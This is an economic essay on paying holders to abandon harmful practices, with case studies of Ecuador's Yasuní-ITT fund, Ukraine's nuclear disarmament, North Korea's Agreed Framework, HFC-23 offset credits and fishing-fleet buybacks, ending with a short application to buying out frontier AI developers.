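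Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set up a trust fund in August 2010 to collect the money over 13 years. The fund was to pay for renewable energy projects, whose returns would go to conservation and social programmes. A six-member steering committee decided how to spend the money. Ecuador's government held three seats, including the chair, who had the casting vote. Donor governments held two, so they could not block a project that Ecuador's government wanted.

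Ecuador gave larger donors a certificate for the amount they had contributed. The certificate paid no interest and did not expire as long as Ecuador left the oil alone. Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010) advised setting the minimum contribution for a certificate low enough that most contributors would have a right to a refund. The steering committee later lowered the minimum from $100,000 to $50,000, which still excluded almost all individuals.

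If Ecuador decided to start prospecting for the oil, the holder of a certificate could claim its face value. Under the donor contract, UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, the claim was against Ecuador's government rather than UNDP. Any money the fund had not yet committed to projects would go towards repayment. The government would owe the rest, so a donor whose money had already been spent on a dam would depend on the government's willingness to pay.

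Ecuador also set a deadline. The fund needed $100 million by the end of 2011, or the government could end the initiative and refund the donors. UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) shows that the fund had received about $2.6 million by then. Ecuador continued the initiative anyway. In August 2012 its negotiators said they had mobilized more than $117 million, but donors had deposited only $5.45 million of this, and almost $51 million was technical cooperation that would not go through the fund.

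According to CBD, donors had committed $52.2 million to the fund and deposited $10.2 million by mid-August 2013. A debt swap with Italy accounted for $44 million of the commitments. The governments of Chile, Colombia, Georgia and Turkey had given $100,000 each. Ecuador had also opened a national trust, and Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $50,000* (2013) put the combined total in the fund and the trust at $13.3 million, which Correa calculated was 0.37% of the target.

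Correa cancelled the initiative on 15 August 2013. "The world has failed us," he said on national television, as quoted in ZComm's *Resource Extraction and the Yasuni National Park*. He promised that drilling would affect no more than 1% of the park, according to AFP's *Ecuador dumps Amazon 'nature-for-oil' scheme* (2013).

Most donors got their money back. The financial statement in UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* shows refunds of $8.6 million by the end of 2014, out of about $9.9 million from contributors other than Ecuador. But this was an easy test of the guarantee because the fund had not transferred any money to projects, so the account still held enough to cover most of the claims.

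Oil production in the ITT fields began in 2016. In a referendum in August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground. The Constitutional Court had allowed a year for the withdrawal, but by August 2024 the government had only begun to close the wells and expected to finish around the end of the decade. So foreign governments that refused to pay may still get part of what they wanted, after years of drilling and at Ecuador's expense.

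### Waiting for Ecuador or doubting it

Parts of this history fit Harstad's model well. Until 2013 the oil stayed in the ground whether or not anyone paid, so donors lost nothing by waiting. Many countries stood to benefit, and none was likely to pay $3.6 billion alone. When the fund missed its 2011 target, Ecuador let the offer stand, as Harstad would expect of a holder that still hoped to be paid. Donors could reasonably conclude they had more time. Contributions didn't speed up much afterwards. About $3.7 million arrived in the first seven and a half months of 2013, after $3.9 million in all of 2012.

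The price fits the basic model less well. Ecuador asked for only half of what it expected to earn from the oil, but a holder in that model never sells for less than what it would gain by using the good. The offer makes sense if Ecuador also valued the untouched forest at $3.6 billion or more. Many of its citizens apparently did care about the forest. Amazon Watch, an environmental group, cited a poll in which 90% wanted to leave the oil untapped. In an extension of the model, Harstad finds that this kind of attachment hurts the holder, because a payer that knows the holder is reluctant to use the good has less reason to hurry.

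The main rival explanation for the delay is that donors distrusted Ecuador. *L'initiative Yasuní-ITT* (Omniscience, 2012), a French book on the initiative, reports that Germany in particular had asked for guarantees about how the fund would manage its money because of Ecuador's reputation for corruption and clientelism. It says the trust fund was also meant to reassure donors after 15 years of political instability. A new president could have dropped the plan.

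Critics also accused Correa of undermining the initiative. In REDD-Monitor's *Ecuador plans to drill for oil in the Yasuni National Park* (2013), Joan Martinez Alier wrote that Correa had been boycotting it internally since 2009. An article republished by Amazon Watch reported that the state oil company had pushed ahead in a neighbouring block and that roads were under construction at the edge of the ITT area. Alberto Acosta, a former energy minister who helped design the plan, complained to the World Rainforest Movement that the government was expanding oil production elsewhere in the Amazon while taking credit for Yasuní.

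Donors who were waiting thought Ecuador might leave the oil alone even if they didn't pay, while those who distrusted Ecuador thought it might drill even if they did. According to the article on Amazon Watch, Germany offered $50 million in technical assistance for Yasuní rather than for the ITT project. This suggests distrust, or at least an objection to the deal itself, because a government that was only waiting to see whether it needed to pay would have had no reason to spend the money on something else nearby.

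Ecuador's preparations for drilling could have made donors either more or less willing to pay. A new road next to the oil field could have persuaded donors who were waiting that time was running out, but it could also have suggested to those who already doubted Ecuador that the government had never meant to keep its side of the bargain. A holder in this position has to persuade payers that it will go ahead if they don't pay and that it won't if they do.

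Donors also had objections that had little to do with timing or trust. Amazon Watch pointed out that contributors would receive no carbon credits to count towards their own emissions targets. Acosta thought industrialized countries saw the contributions as development aid rather than as a shared responsibility, which would have put Yasuní in competition with every other aid project. The climate benefit was also uncertain. Ecuador estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which at $3.6 billion comes to about $9 a tonne. But if other producers had pumped more oil to replace Ecuador's, donors would have paid more for each tonne actually avoided.

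Waiting probably explains the weak response to the deadline better than it explains the overall shortfall. A donor had no reason to think about when to pay unless it believed that leaving the oil in the ground was worth the money and that Ecuador would honour the deal. Many donors seem to have doubted one or both.

Harstad's model can account for some of the distrust. A negative D can reflect the cost of stopping the seller from taking back what it has sold, and a donor would have had few ways to keep Ecuador from drilling ten or twenty years later. If that cost is high enough, no sale price suits both sides, but renting may still work. Ecuador was offering indefinite restraint by a foreign government, which is closer to a sale. If Ecuador had asked for a payment after each year without drilling, donors would have had to trust it for only a year at a time.

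## Hold-up after one side has taken a step it cannot take back

If the Yasuní fund had already spent its donors' money on a dam, Ecuador could have demanded more before agreeing to leave the oil in the ground, and the donors would have found it much harder to walk away. This would have been hold-up, as when a builder demands a third more once the old kitchen is gone.

### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, credit Victor Goldberg with the term "hold-up" and explain the problem with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's daily costs of $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. Once the press is installed, no other publisher will offer more than $3,500 a day. The first publisher can then claim that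 business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500, and the owner is better off accepting.

The $2,000 difference between the agreed rent and the next best offer is what Klein and colleagues call an appropriable quasi-rent. Without a second publisher, the owner would have even more to lose. He would accept any rent above $2,500 a day rather than move the press, because moving it would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs.

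The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper needs its press every day, so he can invent a breakdown or unusually high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Even an enforceable contract only partly protects the publisher, because the paper loses money while the court case goes on. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait longer and use a press anywhere in the country, generally don't.

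Oliver Williamson, another economist who developed the idea, was interested in the investments that people never make because they expect the other party to hold them up. According to the summary in Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), he argued that if an investment would be worth much less in any other use, the investor may refuse to make it unless both parties belong to the same firm.

Hold-up is possible because contracts have gaps. Nobody can list in advance every excuse a publisher might give for paying less. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, defined ownership as having all the rights over an asset that the contract doesn't list. If one firm buys the other, it gains those rights and no longer has to fear hold-up over the asset, but the firm it bought now has less reason to invest.

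Oliver Hart and John Moore later showed that more elaborate contracts may not help if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Other economists found that this depends on what a court can observe. If the court can at least see whether the seller delivered, a fairly simple contract may get both sides to invest efficiently. In an abandonment deal, an outsider who can confirm the dismantling may therefore be able to protect the holder as well as the payer.

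Hold-up resembles time inconsistency in that a party departs from an earlier plan. But time inconsistency doesn't require the other side to have taken an irreversible step. A payer may threaten a blockade and later decide against it, even if the holder has done nothing because of the threat. In a hold-up, the party that reopens the terms may have wanted the new terms all along. The publisher always wanted to pay less for the press, and once the press is installed, the owner can no longer refuse.

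### How far each side can move the price

Suppose the holder in the running example dismantles first and is then due 75. The practice was worth 50 to it, but restarting would cost 10, so the practice is now worth only 40. If the payer offers 45 instead of 75, and the holder expects no better offer, the holder does better to accept than to restart. It then ends up worse off than if it had never agreed to stop.

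The more thoroughly the holder has dismantled, the less the payer needs to offer. If restarting would cost 30, an offer of 21 would be enough. If it would cost more than 50, the holder would not restart even if it received nothing, so the payer could keep the whole 75.

The high restart cost that protects the payer in the resumption condition also weakens the holder's position once it has dismantled its equipment. The holder therefore has most reason to delay the kind of dismantling that would most reassure the payer. It may offer to switch off its equipment first and destroy it only after being paid.

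Now suppose the payer pays 75 first, and the holder stops but keeps a reserve capacity that it could restart for 10. An AI developer that has secretly kept a copy of its model weights could restart for even less. The holder then threatens to resume unless it is paid more. Resuming would be worth 40 to the holder and would cost the payer 100, so both sides would prefer any second payment between 40 and 100 to resumption. If they split the difference, the payer pays another 70 and has then spent 145 to prevent a loss of 100. The holder still has its reserve and can make the same demand again.

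The holder can still demand a large payment when restarting is expensive. At a restart cost of 45, it would settle for as little as 5, but the payer stands to lose 100, so splitting the gains from a settlement equally would set the payment at 52.5. The threat stops being credible only when the restart cost and the expected penalty add up to at least 50, as in the resumption condition. Below that level, the holder can profit from its reserve without ever resuming the practice, so even perfect detection of a restart would not stop it from asking for payment.

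Parties who fear hold-up may spend money to protect themselves. Klein and colleagues give the example of a publisher that pays for standby printing facilities it would not otherwise need. In an abandonment deal, the payer might build defences against the practice so it can refuse a second demand, and the holder might keep spare parts so it can refuse a low offer. If both sides keep their word, this money is wasted. The spare parts can also cause trouble, because the payer cannot easily tell whether the holder is protecting itself or preparing to ask for more.

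In ordinary business, the prospect of future orders discourages much of this behaviour. Klein and colleagues think companies rely heavily on it because lawsuits are expensive. This prospect helps less when two governments make a single deal over a single capability, unless they have other dealings they want to protect.

### Ukraine's nuclear warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had on its territory about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, for missiles and bombers that could reach the United States, and about 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former American diplomat who took part in the events, describes how Ukraine gave them all up.

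Ukraine gave up the tactical warheads first and got no money for them at the time. Shipments to Russia began at the end of 1991. In March 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped them because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons. He let them resume within about a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling. By early May Russia had almost all of the warheads.

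In August 1993 Ukraine asked for compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads it had already transferred to Russia. Russia refused to supply reactor fuel in return. But Ukraine still had the strategic warheads. That November its parliament claimed that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42% of them, and repeated the demand for compensation. Ukrainian negotiators then made clear that they would not agree to any deal over the strategic warheads without payment for the tactical ones.

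Russia gave way in January 1994, when President Boris Yeltsin promised Ukraine compensation. He did so in a private letter because his government feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. The next month, the two countries agreed that Russia would write off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. This probably cost Russia much less than the face value, since the American negotiator Strobe Talbott had already pointed out that Russia had little prospect of collecting the debt. In May 1996 a dispute over the write-off nearly stopped the last shipments of strategic warheads. If Ukraine had handed over its whole arsenal in 1992, it would have been much less likely to get this money.

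Ukraine insisted on better terms for the strategic warheads. Under the Trilateral Statement, which Kravchuk, Yeltsin and US President Bill Clinton signed on 14 January 1994, Russia would take the warheads and supply Ukraine with fuel rods for its nuclear power stations, to compensate for the value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads. The two deliveries were to happen at the same time. Within ten months, Ukraine had to send at least 200 warheads and Russia had to send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium.

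American money removed two obstacles. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced the ministry $60 million on uranium it was already buying from Russia. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling its missiles, bombers and silos.

Russia and Ukraine then agreed on monthly schedules. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and fuel began to arrive by April, after Ukraine had complained that Russia was slow to start. The last warheads left on 31 May 1996, one day before the deadline. On average, Ukraine sent about 70 a month. Each shipment was irreversible, but if Russia had stopped delivering fuel, Ukraine could have stopped the trains after losing a small part of its arsenal.

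### Assurances without a delivery date

Ukraine also wanted protection from Russia. It proposed a treaty that would guarantee its security, but the American government didn't want a treaty that it would have to submit to the Senate. American officials offered "assurances" instead, because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States had made to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both. Before the signing of the Trilateral Statement, the Americans therefore stated for the record that the word meant "assurances" in the weaker English sense, and the Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this.

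The United States, Britain and Russia gave these assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if it became a victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons. All the signatories agreed to consult one another if questions arose about the commitments.

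In an interview with Arms Control Today, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), the historian Mariana Budjeryn says that only the consultation clause of the Budapest Memorandum was new, and that the rest came almost word for word from earlier documents. Ukraine had wanted a binding treaty or stated consequences for a breach, and knew it was getting neither.

Ukraine could exchange warheads for fuel one month at a time, but it needed the promise to respect its borders to last indefinitely. By June 1996 it had no warheads left to withhold if that promise was broken. It was then like a holder in the running example with a restart cost far above 50.

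Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls both acts egregious breaches of the 1994 commitments. The signatories were due to consult in Paris on 5 March 2014. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. The American and British ministers issued a statement supporting Ukraine's sovereignty. Budjeryn faults both countries for making so little use of the memorandum afterwards, when they could have presented their military aid as a way of honouring it.

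Strictly speaking, this was a breach rather than a hold-up, because Russia was not seeking better terms for the warheads. As in a hold-up, though, Ukraine had already disarmed and could no longer respond by suspending its own side of the deal. Pifer judged the process a success in 2011, before either breach, and that judgment still seems right about the exchange of warheads for fuel, money and debt relief.

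### Whether Ukraine could have kept or used the weapons

Those who think Ukraine had little to give up often say that it could not have fired the missiles. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes an official US history according to which launch authority remained in Moscow. But Pifer reports that the Russian and Ukrainian governments both said a launch needed orders from Russian headquarters and from Ukraine's president. He adds that American officials thought Ukraine might be able to acquire the technical means to launch alone.

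Ukrainian forces also had sole physical control of the warheads in storage, as American officials discovered to their surprise in late 1993. Russia had removed their firing devices. Budjeryn thinks that Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons "with some effort", but that they would not have deterred Russia. The missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them unsuitable for most Russian targets.

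Keeping the arsenal in working order would have been harder still. Soon after independence, missile force officers told Ukrainian officials that the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years and that many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and did not produce tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and must be replaced as it decays. Maintaining the arsenal would probably have cost billions of dollars, or even tens of billions. In The National Interest's *Ukraine and the Bomb*, the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee puts the cost of a full weapons programme at $60 billion over ten years.

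The government never published the officers' assessment. Pifer suggests publishing it might have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. A holder has good reason to hide that its capability is losing value, because a payer who knew this could wait for a lower price.

These arguments are about what the weapons were worth to Ukraine, the 50 in the example. They show that Ukraine might have accepted a low price, but not that it had to. The United States and Russia badly wanted the warheads gone, so they may have been willing to pay much more. Yuri Kostenko, who led Ukraine's delegation in talks with Russia while he was environment minister, published a history of the disarmament in 2020. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* calls the book a robust argument that Ukraine could have obtained a better deal.

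Budjeryn considers the deal fair. If Ukraine had refused to disarm, she writes in a passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft (2023), "it is doubtful whether it would be a country at all." That is a reason to give up the weapons, but it doesn't address Kostenko's claim, which is about what Ukraine received in return. Ukraine might well have got more fuel or debt relief by holding out longer. It was less likely to get a binding guarantee, because neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration was willing to sign one.

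### North Korea's freeze

The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea instead left the most important irreversible steps until the end. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium for weapons, and two larger reactors under construction. The two countries signed the agreement in Geneva, and the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated the text as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

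North Korea would freeze all three reactors and eventually dismantle them, and in return it would get two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material. According to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, the new reactors were to have a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a completion date of 2003. An encyclopedia entry on the *Agreed Framework* puts the cost at $4 billion, most of it from South Korea.

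Until the first new reactor was ready, North Korea would also receive heavy fuel oil to replace the energy it lost through the freeze. According to Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, deliveries had to start within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year. NTI adds that 150,000 tons were due by October 1995. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

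The main steps were to happen in this order:

| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| First months | Shuts down its reactor, stops construction and lets inspectors seal the spent fuel | Start delivering oil and organize the reactor project |
| During construction | Keeps the freeze in place | Build the new reactors and supply oil every year |
| Before the key nuclear parts arrive | Lets inspectors check whether its original declaration was correct and complete | Deliver the parts after North Korea complies |
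| At completion | Finishes dismantling its old reactors | Finish the new reactors |

The freeze came within weeks, but North Korea could undo it quickly by breaking the seals and restarting the reactor. It did not have to finish dismantling until it had the new reactors. The other side could withhold the nuclear parts until the inspectors had done their work, and without those parts its buildings in North Korea would be of little use to anyone. For most of the agreement's duration, either side could therefore leave without having given up what mattered most to it.

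This arrangement limited hold-up, but it gave the payer a reason to delay. The freeze had stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon, which was what the United States most urgently wanted. Suppose the payer in the running example can get a freeze for 6 a year. The holder receives a little more than the 5 it gives up, and the payer avoids a yearly loss of 10. Paying 6 every year costs 60 in present value, compared with 75 for permanent dismantling. As long as the payer trusts the freeze to last, it would rather keep paying 6 a year and put off buying the dismantling. A holder that agreed to the freeze because it expected the larger payment may then look for a new source of leverage.

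The reactor project did fall far behind schedule. The consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan set up to run it broke ground in August 1997 but did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, too late to finish in 2003. Oil shipments were also often late, partly because the US Congress was reluctant to pay for them.

Meanwhile, North Korea seems to have been working on uranium enrichment, which would give it a way to make weapons material without the frozen reactors. The entry on the *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, as saying that the United States had known about this cheating since 1998. Inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm that the reactor was off, but they could not tell from this whether North Korea was enriching uranium elsewhere.

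### The collapse and who caused it

In October 2002 an American delegation confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang about enrichment. The Americans reported that the officials had admitted to a programme, which North Korea later denied. In November the consortium suspended the oil deliveries. In December North Korea removed the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003 and restarted the reactor soon afterwards. It conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

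On one reading, North Korea had already broken the deal when it began to enrich uranium in secret. The freeze applied to its plutonium facilities, but as NTI notes, North Korea also had to remain in the NPT and take steps to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. Both countries had renounced enrichment facilities in that declaration. On this reading, the United States had no reason to keep paying, because North Korea took the oil while working on another route to a bomb.

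On the opposite reading, the United States and its partners failed first. North Korea froze its reactors promptly and kept them frozen for eight years, while construction of the new reactors barely began and the oil came late. Relations with Washington also improved much less than the agreement had led North Korea to expect. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", which was hardly consistent with the promised assurances. A government in this position might have seen enrichment as insurance against never getting the reactors.

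The evidence of a breach is stronger against North Korea. The construction delays were plain to everyone, and North Korea could have responded openly by suspending the freeze. A secret enrichment programme was incompatible with the declaration. But this doesn't show that North Korea meant to cheat when it signed. The reactor project was already behind schedule by 1998, so the dates fit a later loss of confidence in the other side about as well as a plan to cheat from the start.

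Because North Korea had not dismantled anything important, it could return to making plutonium within months. It still had about 8,000 spent fuel rods from before 1994, and said in 2003 that it had reprocessed them. The consortium formally ended the reactor project in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion on a site where nobody else would take over the work.

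## How buyouts can attract new holders and larger threats

Yeltsin promised Ukraine compensation in a private letter so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same. If outsiders learn that a payer will spend money to end a practice, some may look for a way to get paid.

Holders who expect an offer may make the practice more profitable or more harmful before they negotiate. Newcomers may take up the practice so that they can be paid to stop. Rivals may take over the business that a holder has given up, for its profits rather than for a buyout. A payer that could convincingly promise never to pay again would discourage the newcomers but not the rivals.

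### Why the payer finds it hard to refuse

Suppose it costs a newcomer 60 to take up the practice in the running example. The practice is worth 50 to it, so it would not start for the profits alone. If it expects a buyout at 75, it gains 15 by starting. It may start even if the buyout is uncertain. If it puts the chance of a buyout at q and would continue the practice without one, its expected return is 75q + 50(1 − q). This is more than 60 when q is above 0.4, so to deter newcomers, the payer needs them to believe the chance is below 40%.

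A promise not to pay would deter newcomers if they believed it. But the promise is time inconsistent, because each new holder offers the payer the same bargain and refusing it leaves the payer 25 worse off. A newcomer could work this out before spending the 60.

Refusing can still be worthwhile if other newcomers are watching. The payer loses 25 by refusing, but saves 75 for each newcomer it deters. Deterring even one who would have arrived ten years later is worth about 26 today. But an elected government may leave office before it benefits, and it has to bear the harm in the meantime.

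### Raising the value of the threat

In Harstad's model of delay, the holder's expected payoff is C/δ, where C is its own value from using the good and δ is the discount factor, provided the price is at least C/δ. If the holder in the example raises C from 50 to 60, its expected payoff rises by 11.1, from 55.6 to 66.7. It would therefore be willing to spend up to 11.1 on an improvement that adds only 10 to its value from using the good.

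The payer buys sooner when C is higher. At a price of 75, the same increase in C doubles the chance of a purchase in a given year from 22% to 44%. This outweighs the opposing effect, which is that a holder that may sell is less likely to use the improvement. Harstad suggests that a forest owner could raise C by building roads, adding logging capacity or negotiating access to timber markets.

The bonus is small in the example, and it shrinks further as the discount factor approaches 1. More importantly, the holder invests at least as much as if it were certain to use the good, so some of that investment is wasted whenever the payer buys.

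In the same model, the holder gains nothing by increasing the payer's loss, E. If the price stays the same, the payer buys no sooner, and if the price rises, the payer buys less often. This result depends on the payer being free to avoid negotiations. If the two sides are certain to meet and split the gains equally, increasing E by 10 raises the price by 5, so the holder would profit from becoming more dangerous.

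The payer could instead try to reduce C, for example through a boycott. Harstad finds that this doesn't help the payer if the price is fixed. If the two sides split the gains equally, each unit taken off C saves the payer 0.5 through a lower price but costs the holder 1.11.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Harstad's payer buys a single good at one price. Paying by the ton gives the holder a more direct reason to increase the harm, as happened under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, created the CDM to let projects in developing countries earn a credit for each ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in rich countries bought the credits to meet their obligations.

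Many early credits came from factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Making 100 tons of HCFC-22 also produces 1.5 to 4 tons of a waste gas, HFC-23. The CDM counted each ton of this gas as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide.

Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, calculated the returns for a plant whose waste gas came to 3% of its output, at a credit price of €10. A kilogram of refrigerant sold for about €1.60. Destroying the waste gas from making it cost €0.09 and earned credits worth €3.51. The plant could therefore make more than twice as much from destroying waste as from selling refrigerant, and could profit from making refrigerant that nobody wanted.

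The CDM's Executive Board, which approved projects, tried to prevent this. It admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and it refused credits for waste gas above 3% of output. The nineteen plants that joined had made essentially all the refrigerant produced in developing countries in 2005.

Wara suspected that some plants had inflated their figures during the baseline years. From 2002 to 2004 the participants' output grew by 50%, while analysts had predicted 33% for the industry. Wara could not tell whether the extra growth came from inflated figures or from demand for refrigerant. He also pointed out that the plants reported waste gas averaging 2.99% of output, almost exactly the limit, although DuPont had reduced its waste gas to 1.3% at its American plant.

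The waste figures are weaker evidence than they look. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 12 of the plants averaged 3.2% waste in 2002, before their owners knew about the credits. The owners may have had little reason to improve, but they do not seem to have made their plants dirtier on average.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) has better evidence because it compares the same plants at different times. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Munnings and colleagues describe one of Schneider's cases, a plant that sharply cut or even stopped refrigerant production once it had earned all the credits it could for the period.

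In their own study, they estimated what the 12 plants, in China and Mexico, would have emitted without the CDM and compared this with the credits the plants earned from 2006 to 2013. In the middle scenario, about 5,900 of the 41,500 tons of HFC-23 that earned credits were not real reductions. But the plants also destroyed about 5,900 tons without earning credits, because the Board had frozen their baselines while refrigerant production would have kept growing. Under other assumptions about growth, the net result ranges from 8,000 tons over-credited to 34,000 tons under-credited. Some plants probably did exploit the rules, but the scheme as a whole may not have increased emissions.

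Credits were still an expensive way to buy the reductions. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, but expected rich countries to pay hundreds of millions of euros. The credits also gave governments a reason not to ban the emissions, since a ban would have made plants ineligible for credits. China instead taxed the credit revenue at 65%.

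### Could the Board have refused?

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, argued that the Board would have had trouble even with perfect information. Suppose a plant would emit 100 tons without treatment and 10 tons with it, while its owner's next best business would emit 5. The plant is profitable only with credits. The Board would prefer that it never opened, and might announce that such plants will get no credits. But once the plant is running, the Board can either refuse credits and get 100 tons of emissions or grant them and get 10. The owner expects the Board to grant credits, so he opens the plant.

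Calel claims that repeating the game would not help, because owners do best by always opening plants, and the Board then does best by always giving in. This argument shows only that the bad outcome can persist. As Calel notes, each plant would probably have a different owner. An owner who expects the Board to refuse would lose money by opening a plant, and has no reason to accept that loss just to make the Board more likely to give in to the next owner.

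China argued for admitting new refrigerant plants, but the Board refused, and by 2016 plants built after 2003 still could not earn credits. The drawback was that new plants could go on releasing their HFC-23 into the air. A payer can therefore keep a promise not to pay newcomers, at least when the rule is written down and other governments are willing to defend it.

### Fishing boats that come back

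When a fishing fleet has grown too large for the fish stock, governments often buy and scrap boats or buy up licences. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) discussed the complaint that new capacity tends to gradually return afterwards. In a follow-up, *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues explain that owners may anticipate the next buyback.

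An owner who expects a buyback has less to lose from a bad investment. Suppose a boat costs 100 and is equally likely to earn 130 or 50 over its life. On average it earns 90, so it isn't worth building. If owners can rely on the government to pay 80 for a failing boat, the average return rises to 105, and the boat becomes worth building. Squires, Joseph and Groves (2006), in *Buybacks in Fisheries*, likewise warn that buybacks can encourage investment by putting a floor under the price of boats and licences.

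Sellers can also use the buyout money to return to the fishery. Squires and colleagues describe how an owner could sell an active boat to the government and then buy an unused permit for much less. Hill (2001), testifying to Congress about three American buybacks, said that they had initially removed between 10% and 24% of fishing capacity. In the New England groundfish fishery, previously inactive boats then started fishing, because the programme did nothing to stop them. Having fewer competitors made fishing more attractive, even for owners who did not expect a buyout of their own.

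Replacement of bought-out boats is hardest to prevent when the fish cross borders. Italy bought back boats that caught swordfish with drift nets in the Mediterranean, and according to Squires and colleagues this allowed other countries to expand their fleets. A promise by Italy never to hold another buyback would not have changed that outcome, because the foreign fleets wanted the swordfish rather than a buyout payment.

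Japan and an industry organization had more success buying back Pacific tuna boats, though some fleets outside the agreement also expanded. Japan is the main market for sashimi-grade tuna, so a boat that could not sell there would struggle to make a profit. This gave the buyers a possible way to deter boats they had not paid for. *Buybacks in fisheries*, a paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, cautions that stiff trade penalties can also hurt cooperating countries, which makes the threat of penalties less credible.

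### Cut-off dates, baselines, entry bans and final offers

A payer can limit payments to holders who had the capability before some past date, so that nobody can qualify by starting now. This rule kept new refrigerant plants from collecting money but not from polluting. It works well against a newcomer that would start only for the payment. If a newcomer would start anyway, the payer is left with the harm and no agreement to end it.

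Fixing the baseline before announcing a buyout prevents existing holders from inflating what they sell. As Munnings and colleagues point out, the CDM's scheme for HFC-23 became public in 2003 but counted production through 2004, so plants had a year or more to raise their output. They recommend not announcing a scheme while participants can still change their baselines. A government that has to debate its spending in public would need to choose baseline years from well before the debate began.

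However, an old baseline does not lower the price a holder will accept. Suppose a holder has already invested enough to raise the value of its practice from 50 to 80. If the payer offers 75 based on the old value, the holder will refuse. An old baseline deters such investments only if holders know about it before they invest.

Squires and colleagues regard a ban on entry as a critical precondition for a fishing buyback. Even a ban that keeps out every new boat may fail, because the remaining owners can use larger or more effective boats under the same number of licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls this "capital stuffing". Tradable catch quotas may help, since they limit the catch instead of the number of boats, but Clark and colleagues conclude that quotas cannot be relied on to remove the problem of anticipated buybacks entirely, and suggest combining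 them with taxes. On the high seas, countries have a customary right to fish, so a group of payers may have no legal power to keep others out.

The payer might instead make one final offer to all current holders and then close the scheme for good. Holders who believe the offer is final have a reason to accept now, while those who don't may wait for a better one. A fixed fund with no authority to borrow would be more convincing than a promise, but a legislature can always create another fund. Making the holders who stay in business pay for the buyout would do more to reduce the temptation to count on another one. Anyone who wanted to keep a boat in Australia's northern prawn fishery had to buy 30% of its fishing units from other boats, so owners could not count on taxpayers to rescue a bad investment.

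When restraint costs money every year, ending payments may lead recipients to resume the harmful practice. The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. The ban was a fairly credible way to end European demand, but it also removed much of the income that chemical plants earned from destroying the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would emit the equivalent of about 112 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if they left the CDM when their first crediting periods ended.

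### When a rival AI developer is months behind

Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies would do it just to be paid to stop. But a developer already close to the frontier might spend a little more to qualify for a buyout. Newcomers are a greater worry where entry is cheap. For example, someone could retrain a published model for a harmful purpose and ask for payment not to release the result.

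For frontier models, replacement is likely to matter more. Suppose a government pays the leading developer 75 to abandon a capability, but a rival reaches the same capability six months later and causes the same harm of 10 a year. The government has avoided a loss of only about 5. A two-year gap would avoid a loss of 19, and the gap would have to be more than 13 years to justify the price.

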